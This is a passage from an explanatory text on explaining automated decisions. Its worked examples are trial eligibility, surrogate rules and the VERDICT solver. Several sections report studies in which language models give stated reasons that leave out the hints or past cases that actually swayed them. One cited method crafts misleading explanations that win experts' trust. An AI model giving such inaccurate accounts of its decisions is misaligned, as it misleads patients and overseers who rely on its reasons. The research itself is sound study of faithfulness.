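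A letter can reorganise some of the solver's reasoning without harm. For example, it might mention only kidney function even if Hospital A's solver checked age, cancer stage and medicines first. Adding information is riskier. "Your kidneys would not clear the trial drug fast enough" may be true and more helpful than the number 45, but the solver did not use it to reach the decision. A letter could avoid confusing the rule with its rationale by stating separately what the rule requires and why the protocol includes it.

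### Rules fitted to another model's decisions

At Hospital B, the analyst needs some way to judge how well the surrogate rule describes the network. Two measures are common for a rule of the form "if this condition holds, the outcome is that". *Coverage* is the share of cases to which the rule applies. For such a rule, fidelity is the share of those cases in which the model's output matches it:

**coverage = cases that meet the condition ÷ all cases**

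**fidelity = cases that meet the condition and receive the predicted outcome ÷ cases that meet the condition**

Suppose that Hospital B's network has screened eight patients, including the woman with the eGFR of 38:

| Age | eGFR | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 82 | eligible |
| 55 | 74 | eligible |
| 59 | 66 | eligible |
| 63 | 58 | eligible |
| 71 | 43 | not eligible |
| 74 | 38 | not eligible |
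| 78 | 35 | not eligible |
| 82 | 31 | not eligible |

The kidney rule, "eGFR below 45 → not eligible", applies to four of the eight patients, and the network rejected all four. The rule therefore has 50% coverage and 100% fidelity, but the rule "age over 70 → not eligible" has the same scores. A rule can also get perfect fidelity by applying to very few patients. For example, "eGFR below 33 → not eligible" matches the network's decision but covers only one patient.

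To separate the kidney rule from the age rule, the analyst needs cases where only one of them applies. Suppose the analyst invents two files, one for a 50-year-old with an eGFR of 38 and one for a 75-year-old with an eGFR of 60. The network accepts the first and rejects the second. Each rule now applies to five of the ten cases. The age rule still matches the network's decision in all five, but the kidney rule matches it in only four, so the kidney rule's fidelity falls to 80%.

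The woman's letter therefore gave the wrong reason. The network probably rejected her because of her age, although the protocol admits any adult. Past patients' records might never have revealed this, because kidney function tends to decline with age and the two rules would usually give the same decision. The ten cases don't prove the age rule. The network might be using something else that tends to change with age, such as the number of medicines a patient takes.

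In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) point out that an explanation can have high fidelity and still fail to reflect the biases of a *black box*, a model whose workings people can't follow because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. They developed a method for generating misleading explanations, for example by leaving out sensitive features, and tested the results on experts in the relevant field. The explanations could lead those experts to trust a model they had good reason to distrust. Hospital B's kidney rule could do the same without anyone intending it, since an analyst choosing between two rules with equal scores would naturally prefer the one that looks like the protocol.

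Researchers have also fitted surrogates to language models. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between pairs of options. In one version the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The surrogate was a logistic regression, which gives each attribute a weight:

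**log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄**

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, and each β is that attribute's weight. The surrogate's "driver" of the choice is the attribute whose product βd contributes most towards the predicted option.

On new problems, the surrogate predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. When the language models had to name the attribute that mattered most, they named the one driving the surrogate only 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 36.8% when GPT-5-nano chose between software options without extended reasoning to 85.2% when GPT-5-mini used extended reasoning to choose between policies.

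Some of this mismatch comes from the surrogate's wrong predictions. When the surrogate predicts the wrong option, its driver also favours that option, so the driver will seldom be the attribute the language model names. In the remaining cases, either the surrogate's account or the language model's could be wrong. Freedman and Toni treat the surrogate as a reconstruction of the model's priorities, not as the truth about them. The models almost never named a plainly irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of a label's border, so their answers weren't random.

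### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded that Hospital B shouldn't be using its network at all. In a 2019 paper whose title begins *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*, she urges people who make high-stakes decisions to switch to interpretable ones. An *inherently interpretable* model is one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

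1. A surrogate can't match a black box in every case. If it did, the hospital could discard the black box and use the surrogate.
2. The explanation is therefore wrong for some people. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the explanation gives no sign of which one.
3. In high-stakes decisions such errors do serious harm, partly because they hide other errors. If someone mistypes a value, a person reading a short rule may notice its effect, but a person reading the output of a black box probably won't.
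4. Interpretable models are often just as accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. In Rudin's best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have used.
5. This is not a fluke. When many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.
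6. Nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

One reply to the opening premise is that explaining a decision doesn't require a copy of the whole model. "You would have been accepted with an eGFR of 45" can be exactly true of one patient, and the hospital can check it by running the network again with that value. Hospital B's letter would fail this check, which is a reason to run it. But even a true statement of this kind covers only the change it mentions, so the patient wouldn't learn from it that her age also counted against her.

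The claim about accuracy is more open to dispute. It is plausible for tables of factors but much less so for scans or free text, because a short rule can't extract the facts from a clinic letter. For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of stored examples, so that people can see the comparison. The wording of her conclusion also allows for cases in which no interpretable model performs as well. Hospital A's design is a compromise in which a black box still processes the letters, but its output is a list of factor values that a person can compare with the passages they came from.

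MYCIN suggests a different limit. Its rules were interpretable in Rudin's sense, but students who could read every rule still didn't understand why the rules were right.

Rudin's conclusion seems hard to reject for trial eligibility. The protocol is already a rule, so a network that imitates past enrolment decisions adds only the possibility of departing from it.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

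In early tests of models' self-explanations, from around 2023, researchers added a misleading hint or bias to a prompt. Models often followed it, then gave reasons that didn't mention it. Newer models follow such hints less often, so these tests now detect fewer unfaithful explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

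The procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a second case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. A different model predicts how the first will answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

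The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

**gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)**

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of the 30 points that remained, for a score of 30%. A score of 0 means that the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means that it was misleading.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

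They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as a Claude model in place of a GPT-5 one. The models' own explanations still did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points depending on the family. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. If a self-explanation were only a plausible argument for the answer, another model's argument should have worked equally well. The small difference suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that other models' explanations lack. But other models' explanations still produced a large part of the gain, which suggests that much of an explanation's value comes from sensible guesses that any capable model can make.

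Some explanations were misleading. For 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model that gave the explanation, all five predicting models gave the wrong answer after reading it. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

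Explanations of moral dilemmas were the least helpful, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Chance variation in the models' answers explains some of the shortfall, but not most of it. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have allowed a gain of 91.0%, but the gain from its explanations was 34.9%.

These results support another reply to Rudin, that an imperfect explanation can still be informative. But the score is an average, so it may not apply to the single case in the woman's letter. A rule can also predict behaviour without identifying its cause. Hospital B's kidney rule, for example, would have helped an observer predict the network's decisions for most real patients. Testing a rule on cases that differ in only one or two features makes it less likely that the rule will predict well without identifying the cause, but doesn't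 rule it out.

Researchers can also train models to give more faithful explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and checked whether each insertion changed the model's answer. In one of their illustrations, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention that he stayed "secretly" if adding that word changes the answer, and otherwise leave it out. The researchers rewarded the model whenever its explanation followed this principle.

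The score was the correlation between words that changed the answer and words that the explanation mentioned, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For inserted words, training raised the score from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B, both small models. Models trained only to predict whether a word would change their answer got better at the prediction but still failed to mention the word in their explanations.

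There are reasons for caution. Before training, Cheah and colleagues worked out which words mattered, and they didn't update the list as the models changed, so part of the improvement may come from the models' answers drifting towards the old list. The training also made explanations shorter. The improvement barely carried over to a different kind of influence. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on inserted words, scored 0.178 when the influence was a hint such as "my teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen showed no transfer. A hospital would need the training to work for influences that nobody had thought to include.

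### Influences that the reasons leave out

Past decisions are one such influence. An organisation might reasonably show a language model similar earlier cases along with its policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such cases in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They wrote 65 borderline refund, warranty and claim requests under paraphrased policies from nine real companies and agencies, and put three near-copies of each request next to it. Changing only the recorded outcomes of the near-copies from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39.1 percentage points.

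One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six runs. When it was shown three weaker claims marked "deny", it approved none. When the same claims were marked "approve", it approved all six, and a sample reason was that hot water is an advertised amenity that did not function. When it was shown three much stronger claims with no outcomes marked, it refused every time, and a sample reason was that the problem was a minor inconvenience. Both reasons cite the policy and sound sensible. Yao and colleagues didn't measure how often the reasons mention the past cases, but a guest who received either of these couldn't tell that the other cases had changed the decision.

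Four of the seven models followed the recorded outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest Claude and GPT models tested, did not, though the facts of the past cases still affected their decisions. Telling DeepSeek to decide only from the written criteria and the facts reduced the effect of the recorded outcomes from 39.0 points to 29.1. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced it to 21.8. The effect is probably smaller in everyday work, because the researchers chose requests that DeepSeek found borderline and used near-copies of them as the past cases. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request, the effect was 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

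An organisation could try to keep such influences out by making the model settle on its evidence before it decides. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with language models that judge which of two summaries is better. Changing only irrelevant labels, such as whether a summary supposedly came from a language model or an older program, affected both the verdicts and the explanations. They then had the judge write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and score the summaries from those notes without editing the notes. This made the judgments and explanations considerably more stable. The same method would make Hospital C somewhat more like Hospital A, with the notes serving as the factor table, although the model would still decide what overall judgment the notes support.

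In all of these experiments, a model explains its own decision. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) instead asked models to justify outcomes they were given, in hiring, medical triage, credit or law. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age or religion, and five models each answered 80 pairs.

Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level, but the tests used the size of each difference and ignored its direction, which weakens the finding. The size is above zero whenever two texts differ at all, and swapping one white man's name for another's might well produce differences too. The directional comparisons are more informative. Explanations for women were on average 17.3 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct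 reasons than those for Christians, though that result comes from only 40 pairs. Only four of the 25 directional comparisons reported were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. Differences by race were small and not significant.

The language model at Hospital A has the same task as the models in this experiment, so the solver could treat two patients identically and the amount of explanation in their letters could still differ.

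## What can be derived from the rule: reasons, assumptions and pivotal conditions

When a solver makes the decision, the rule and the factor values determine the outcome. We can also use them to derive which facts were enough to produce it, which unknowns it depends on, and what would have to change to reverse it. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, asks similar questions about any automated decision: what the reason for it is, which minimal parts of the case guarantee it, and which minimal changes would lead to a different one.

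Anyone can work out the answers by hand for the 61-year-old trial patient, whose eGFR is 38 and whose file has no medication list.

### Reasons, cores and changes for one patient

A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of facts that guarantees the outcome whatever else is true of the case, and that stops guaranteeing it if any fact is dropped. Every patient with an eGFR of 38 fails the trial's rule, so that fact is sufficient. It is also minimal, because some patients would qualify if no facts were fixed. The low eGFR is the only minimal reason for refusal, since the patient's age and cancer stage both count in favour of eligibility.

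A solver finds the same answer through an *unsatisfiable core*, a set of conditions that cannot all hold together. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the patient is eligible. The trial's four requirements must then hold, and they clash with the facts in the file. Removing the facts one at a time shows which of them cause the clash:

1. Without "age 61", the clash remains, so this fact can go.
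2. Without "stage IV", the clash remains, so this fact can go too.
3. Without "eGFR = 38", the clash disappears, so this fact has to stay.

With the requirements held fixed, the core is "eGFR = 38", which is also the sufficient reason. They match because of a general result. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) showed that the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal sets of facts that are inconsistent with any other decision.

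A *minimal change* is a set of facts whose alteration makes a different outcome possible, where every alteration is needed. Here it is again the eGFR. If the solver can change that number, it can meet all four requirements with, for example, an eGFR of 45 and no anticoagulant. But the file doesn't mention anticoagulants, so the solver has assumed that value. If the patient takes warfarin, an eGFR of 52 would still lead to a refusal.

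So raising the eGFR makes eligibility possible but doesn't guarantee it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a stronger kind of explanation that gives a guarantee. It lists the facts to change and their *support*, the facts that must stay the same for the change to work, whatever else varies. For this patient, the explanation would be "an eGFR of at least 45, provided that you are still an adult with stage IV cancer and take no anticoagulant". Nobody has established whether the patient takes an anticoagulant, so the last condition is an assumption. A letter that promised eligibility at an eGFR of 45 without stating that assumption would be wrong for recipients who take an anticoagulant.

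"eGFR = 38" is also an awkward reason to give, since it doesn't show the patient how far they are from qualifying. Darwiche's tutorial describes *general reasons*, which can use any weaker condition that the case meets. In one example, a classifier returns yes for a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. The general reason is that the person is at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25. For the trial patient, the general reason is "eGFR below 45".

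### Cases with more than one reason

When a patient has an eGFR of 38 and also takes warfarin, the refusal has two minimal sufficient reasons, one for each fact, so reversing it requires changing both.

The opposite can also happen. Under the protocol in which the sponsor's approval can replace both the cancer-stage and the kidney requirement, a patient with stage IV cancer, an eGFR of 38 and no approval is ineligible. The low eGFR doesn't guarantee this by itself, because the sponsor could still approve the patient. The only minimal reason combines the low eGFR with the missing approval, and changing either one would make the patient eligible.

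| Case | Minimal reasons for refusal | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR 38, medicines unknown | eGFR 38 | Raise the eGFR (assuming no anticoagulant) |
| eGFR 38, takes warfarin | eGFR 38; or warfarin | Raise the eGFR and stop warfarin |
| eGFR 38, no approval, under the protocol with approval | eGFR 38 together with no approval | Raise the eGFR; or get approval |

In each row, every reason shares at least one fact with every change, because if a change left all the facts in a sufficient reason alone, the outcome would still follow. In the 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues proved the stronger result that the minimal reasons are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one fact from every minimal change, and that the same is true with "reasons" and "changes" swapped. A program that has listed all the minimal reasons can therefore compute all the minimal changes, and vice versa.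 *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out another consequence, that a factor appears in some minimal reason exactly when it appears in some minimal change.

When a decision has several sufficient reasons, someone has to choose which to report. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use an invented college that admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and also have good grades, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience. One sufficient reason for admitting him is that he passed the exam and has applied before, and another is that he passed the exam and has work experience. Darwiche and Hirth would use the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason, so for Greg they would give the *complete reason*, which combines all the sufficient reasons: he passed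 the exam and either applied before or has work experience.

By that standard, "ineligible because the eGFR is 38" is right for the patient with no medication list but wrong for the patient on warfarin, who would still be ineligible if their kidneys recovered.

An explanation that gives one true reason can also hide another. In a variant of the college example, a rich hometown can substitute for good grades. Susan passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. "She passed the exam and has good grades" is a correct sufficient reason for admitting her, but a reader given only that reason would not learn that the college would have admitted her with poor grades because of her hometown.

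Known links between facts also affect the reasons. If a protocol required stage IV cancer and, separately, cancer that has spread to distant organs, a solver without the link between them would list both facts as the reason for meeting the requirement. The stage alone would be enough, because stage IV means the cancer has spread to distant organs. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that ignoring such links can make reasons longer than necessary.

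### The cost of computing them

Finding one minimal reason takes fairly little computation, about one solver call for each fact with the method used above. Finding all of them can take a great deal. If a benefit has ten legal routes, each with two conditions, and an applicant fails all twenty conditions, there are ten minimal changes, one for each route. But a minimal reason for refusal has to include one failed condition from every route, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, too many to list in a letter.

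Computing a smallest set that overlaps every minimal change is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can manage it in practice. A program can also avoid the list by computing the complete reason, which, according to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), can stay compact even when the number of sufficient reasons becomes very large. If the decision rule is in a suitable form, this computation takes time proportional to the size of the rule.

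In the 2026 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues measured the difference on 3,755 predictions by models that combine many decision trees. Finding one sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average, and finding one change with its support took 2.1 seconds. They also tried to list every alternative case that got a different prediction while differing from the original in as few features as possible. That search hit its five-minute limit for 428 predictions, and one search that finished returned 17,697 alternatives. The sufficient reasons contained nine features on average and the changes only two, which helps explain why people often find an account of what to change easier to use.

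Trial rules are much simpler than these models. In tests of VERDICT, a trial-matching system, the solver took less than a hundredth of a second for each patient and trial. Handling facts missing from the file was the harder problem.

### How VERDICT reaches a decision

In September 2026, researchers at Stanford, UCLA, Emory and the Mayo Clinic published *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, which describes VERDICT in detail. The system takes a trial's criteria, a patient's record and a set of *policies* for handling facts missing from the record.

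A language model turns the criteria into a formula, searches the record for evidence on each condition, and gives each condition a status. A value is *observed* if the record supports it, as with the eGFR of 38. If the record has no evidence but a policy supplies a value, the value is *imputed*, and the system notes which policy it came from. A hospital might, for example, assume that patients don't take medicines their records don't mention. With neither evidence nor an applicable policy, the condition is *unresolved*.

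The solver combines the formula with the observed and imputed values. If all of these can be true at once, the decision is "eligible"; otherwise, it is "ineligible". The solver may give an unresolved condition whichever value makes the patient eligible, so a patient with an eGFR of 52 and no medication list would be found eligible if no policy covered medicines. VERDICT therefore also reports its assumptions.

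**Finding what would reverse a refusal.** VERDICT uses a second kind of solver, called MaxSMT. When a set of conditions can't all hold, it finds a way to satisfy as many as possible. The trial's requirements must hold, while each observed or imputed value may be given up at a cost of one:

**minimise the number of patient values given up, subject to the trial's requirements**

For the patient with an eGFR of 38, giving up that one value is enough, which makes it the *pivotal condition*. For the patient who also takes warfarin, at least two conditions must be given up.

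**Finding the assumptions.** The same solution contains a value for every unresolved condition. Here it includes "takes no anticoagulant".

**Finding what would reverse an acceptance.** For an eligible patient, the solver instead requires the trial's formula to be false and again gives up as few values as possible, this time including assumptions. For the patient with an eGFR of 52, any one of four changes would be enough: an age under 18, a different cancer stage, an eGFR below 45 or an anticoagulant. The solver ranks them equally, so which one it returns depends on the details of its search. A doctor would probably want to know about the anticoagulant, because nobody has checked whether the patient takes one, and would have no use for the age.

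A language model puts the results into words without making a new decision. For numbers, it states the requirement, such as "at least 45", because the solver's specific value is arbitrary. According to the paper's appendix, the text covers assumptions for eligible patients and pivotal conditions for ineligible ones. A summary that followed this literally would tell the patient with an eGFR of 38 that it has to reach 45, but would omit that eligibility would also depend on taking no anticoagulant.

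Some of the assumptions VERDICT reports don't affect the result. Under the protocol that accepts a sponsor's approval, a stage IV patient with an eGFR of 52 qualifies whether or not the sponsor has approved them. If the approval is unresolved, the solver still gives it a value, and VERDICT lists that value with the other assumptions. A coordinator could waste time looking for the approval letter. The appendix calls such entries "inert" and separates them from forced assumptions, which every solution shares, and from those where another value would have worked equally well.

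Changing the pivotal conditions to the values in the solver's solution is certain to reverse the decision if the language model read the criteria and the record correctly.

### Accuracy and missing facts

The researchers tested VERDICT on two sets of patient descriptions paired with real trials. The first has 552 pairs from a 2016 collection known as SIGIR, and its eligibility labels are the majority answer from five differently worded GPT-5 prompts. The second has 363 pairs from TREC, a 2021 search competition, with official human judgments. The researchers compared VERDICT with language models that judged eligibility directly from the record and the criteria. The table gives F1 scores.

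| Benchmark | Language model | VERDICT | Best language-model matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| SIGIR | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| SIGIR | GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| TREC | GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| TREC | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| TREC | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

VERDICT came first every time, though its lead with GPT-4.1 is small enough to be chance. A solver alone isn't enough, since another system that writes solver code for each case scored 0.700 with both GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, below the best ordinary matcher.

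The test is easier than hospital work. The patients are invented, and half of the SIGIR descriptions are shorter than about 440 characters (a few sentences). Real records are long, repetitive and sometimes contradictory.

The researchers traced all 59 TREC cases in which VERDICT, using GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the official judgment:

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| A missing fact that VERDICT and the benchmark treated differently | 31 |
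| A benchmark label that reflected relevance to the patient more than strict eligibility | 14 |
| A mistake in translating the criteria into logic | 10 |
| A criterion that nobody could settle from a patient's record | 3 |
| A trial description with its inclusion criteria missing | 1 |

More than half of the disagreements were therefore about what to presume when a record lacks information, and logic can't settle that. One SIGIR patient is a 65-year-old man with signs of a blood clot in the lung after a hip replacement. VERDICT found him eligible for a trial based on his age and sex, and listed 12 items to confirm at a visit. Its "eligible" means that nothing in the file rules the patient out. One of the language-model matchers found him ineligible because the record contained no scan to confirm the clot and no blood test results. The reference label was "eligible", but both readings make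 sense.

The choice of policy also affects which patients are considered. The researchers warn that a strict policy would turn away patients with sparse records, which are more common among people with interrupted care, language barriers or poor insurance. They didn't measure this effect because their patients were invented. Writing the policy down at least lets a hospital examine and debate it.

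Language models were poor at following a written policy. The researchers measured how often two matchers made the decision required by explicit policies on missing facts. With no policies in the prompt, they did so 62.8% to 70.2% of the time, depending on the matcher and the model. Adding the policies to the prompt made little difference, at 64.8% to 67.9%. In the most favourable setting, the matchers received verified facts with the policy already applied to each missing one, so they had little to do except combine the values. They still made the required decision only 71.4% to 81.1% of the time. A solver always combines the values correctly, provided that the values it receives are right.

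### Whether changing the stated conditions changes the decision

If a system names the conditions that led to a refusal, removing them should lead to an acceptance. The researchers tested this on refused patients:

1. They collected the reasons that a system gave for a refusal.
2. A language model rewrote the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied.
3. Another language model checked that the rewrite was coherent, dealt with the reasons and added no new obstacle.
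4. The original system judged the rewritten record.

The flip rate is the share of accepted rewrites on which the system reversed its decision. A clinician then reviewed 15 to 18 rewrites for each system, and the researchers adjusted the rates to account for the invalid ones.

| System | Model | Flip rate | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSPM, which judges each criterion separately | GPT-4.1 | 26.6% | 24.1% |
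| LLMMatch, which gives a verdict and a short rationale | GPT-4.1 | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| LLMMatch, asked to list the changes needed | GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| Step-by-step matcher | GPT-5 | 59.5% | 67.3% |
| TrialGPT, an earlier published matcher | GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| Step-by-step matcher | GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| VERDICT, run again from the rewritten record | GPT-4.1 | 84.3% | 80.9% |

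The language-model matchers often refused the patient again after the problem they had named was gone, so a patient couldn't rely on their reasons as a list of things to change. Asking LLMMatch outright for such a list raised its low rate by less than nine points. The named reasons could still be true. A matcher that refused the patient on warfarin might mention only the eGFR, which is a sufficient reason, and it would be right to refuse again once the eGFR improved, because the patient would still be on warfarin.

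VERDICT's own result appears only in the appendix, and it is less secure than the table suggests. The guarantee says 100%, but the end-to-end test includes rewriting the record and having a language model read it again, and the researchers put most of the failures down to those steps. The checking model rejected a third of VERDICT's rewrites, compared with 5% of those for LLMMatch. Of the 15 that the clinician reviewed, only seven were valid, and VERDICT reversed its decision on four of the seven. The adjusted rate weights each group of rewrites by the share that the clinician accepted:

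**(0.50 × 218) ÷ (0.50 × 218 + 0.43 × 60) ≈ 81%**

VERDICT reversed its decision on 218 rewrites and kept it on 60. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 56% to 95%, because the 0.50 and the 0.43 are based on so few reviewed cases. The interval for the step-by-step matcher with GPT-4.1, from 65% to 82%, falls entirely within that range. VERDICT is probably better on this test, but the size of its advantage is unclear. Nobody tested the opposite direction, from eligible to ineligible.

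A clinician also compared the written rationales without knowing which system had produced them. In 16 comparisons with ZSPM, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale 13 times and rated three as ties. In 16 comparisons with LLMMatch, the clinician preferred VERDICT's 11 times and LLMMatch's three times, with two ties. VERDICT's largest lead over ZSPM was in identifying open questions and what would change the decision, where it averaged 5.00 out of 5 and ZSPM averaged 3.12.

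One clinician, who was also a coauthor of the paper, judged the rationales. In four of the 16 comparisons with ZSPM, only ZSPM's decision matched the reference label, yet the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in three of those and called the fourth a tie. This is a little worrying, although the labels are imperfect and VERDICT may have been right in some of these cases. A clear account of assumptions and pivotal conditions can evidently appeal to an expert even when it supports the wrong decision. The researchers raise a similar risk, that readers will trust the facts a language model supplied because the proof that uses them is formal.

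### Rules and language models on the same guidelines

VERDICT differs from the other matchers in several ways, so its results don't isolate the effect of letting rules make the decision. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, from October 2026, comes closer to isolating it. In its system, MedDEx, a language model reads the record, a program applies the clinical guideline, and the language model writes the treatment plan. The other systems in the main comparison had the same guidelines and underlying models, but left the guideline decision to the model.

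On MEGA-CDP, a benchmark of 7,458 cases that scores both the decision path and the conclusion, MedDEx's conclusions scored 96.3% for agreement with the reference when it used Qwen3-8B. The best system that left the decision to the model scored 83.7%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 92.2% and 75.0%. On MedGUIDE, a multiple-choice benchmark, MedDEx's lead was under half a point. The guideline often leaves several answers open there, so the language model has to choose among them in both kinds of system.

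The most direct comparison used lung cancer records. The researchers gave a language model and the rule program the same patient facts and cancer stages. Each had to choose one of nine treatment scenarios, such as treatment after surgery. The researchers scored the choices against the plans the patients' doctors had written.

| How the scenario was chosen | Exact match | Match on broader groups |
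|---|---|---|
| Language model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| With the guideline's entry rules added | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| With step-by-step reasoning as well | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| With nine worked examples as well | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| Rule program | 79.9% | 94.2% |

With step-by-step reasoning, the model matched the program at identifying the broader group of scenarios, but it often chose the wrong scenario within that group. The gap in choosing scenarios was largest for cancer that had spread, where the best prompt reached 52.1% and the program 86.8%. The program's 79.9% measures agreement with scenarios that the researchers inferred from doctors' plans using a keyword search. Doctors sometimes depart from guidelines, and a keyword search can misidentify the scenario, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the program applied the rules incorrectly.

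The program's accuracy depended on its inputs. In a related test where the language model also had to supply the facts, the program matched the doctors' scenarios 67.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the structured facts with a free-text profile and a stage the model had guessed, the same program's match rate fell to 24.7%.

MedDEx also provides a small test of post-hoc explanation. A calculator worked out each patient's cancer stage, and the explanation came either from the rules the calculator had applied or from the language model's own reply. The stages were the same in both cases, but a language-model judge scored the reasoning in the rule-based explanations at 70.8 out of 100, compared with 46.5 for the model's replies.

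All three language models tested had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The results show that models of this size often misapply a guideline even when given the right facts, and that longer prompts don't reliably fix this. They don't show whether much stronger models would make the same mistakes. The researchers used two such models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write the rule program, but didn't test either on choosing a scenario directly.

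Other evidence on stronger models is mixed. On the SIGIR benchmark, VERDICT's lead shrank from 0.063 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.016 with GPT-4.1, which suggests that better models need less help. But GPT-5 followed the policies on missing facts about as badly as GPT-5-mini. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models on short, explicit rules, such as a minimum credit score of 680 for refinancing a mortgage. Adding an emotional story about hardship hardly affected the decisions. When the researchers changed a fact that should have reversed the decision, for example raising a score from 672 to 700, the models passed 82.2% of the checks. These rules are far shorter than a cancer guideline, so the results are weak evidence of how the same models would handle one.

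Users could not derive minimal reasons or guaranteed changes from a language model, even if it always chose the right scenario, because the methods for computing them need a complete logical description of whatever makes the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues computed them for neural networks in the 2026 paper, but the largest network had only 1,121 parameters.

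## Turning guidelines and records into logic

A derivation depends on two translations, one from a guideline or statute into a rule and one from the records into factor values. A solver catches few mistakes in either, because a wrong rule or value is usually as logically consistent as the right one.

### From a guideline to a rule

Small words cause much of the trouble. Suppose a protocol reads, "Exclude patients who have had a stroke or take an anticoagulant unless the doctor judges their bleeding risk to be low." The exception could cover both groups:

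**Excluded(p) ↔ (Stroke(p) ∨ TakesAnticoagulant(p)) ∧ ¬LowRisk(p)**

It could also cover only the patients on anticoagulants:

**Excluded(p) ↔ Stroke(p) ∨ (TakesAnticoagulant(p) ∧ ¬LowRisk(p))**

A patient with a past stroke and a low bleeding risk can join only if the exception covers both groups.

The word "or" is also easy to mistranslate after "not". "Patients must not have diabetes or heart disease" means ¬(Diabetes(p) ∨ HeartDisease(p)), which rules out anyone with either condition. Writing it as ¬Diabetes(p) ∨ ¬HeartDisease(p) would rule out only people with both.

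Exceptions are awkward to express in first-order logic because adding facts never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. Guidelines often recommend a standard treatment unless there is a reason not to give it. The rule's author can list each exception as a condition, but then someone has to rule out every exception before the default applies. Some logic languages offer a weaker "not" that means "the program can't derive this". This makes defaults easy to write, but the program then treats any fact missing from the file as false.

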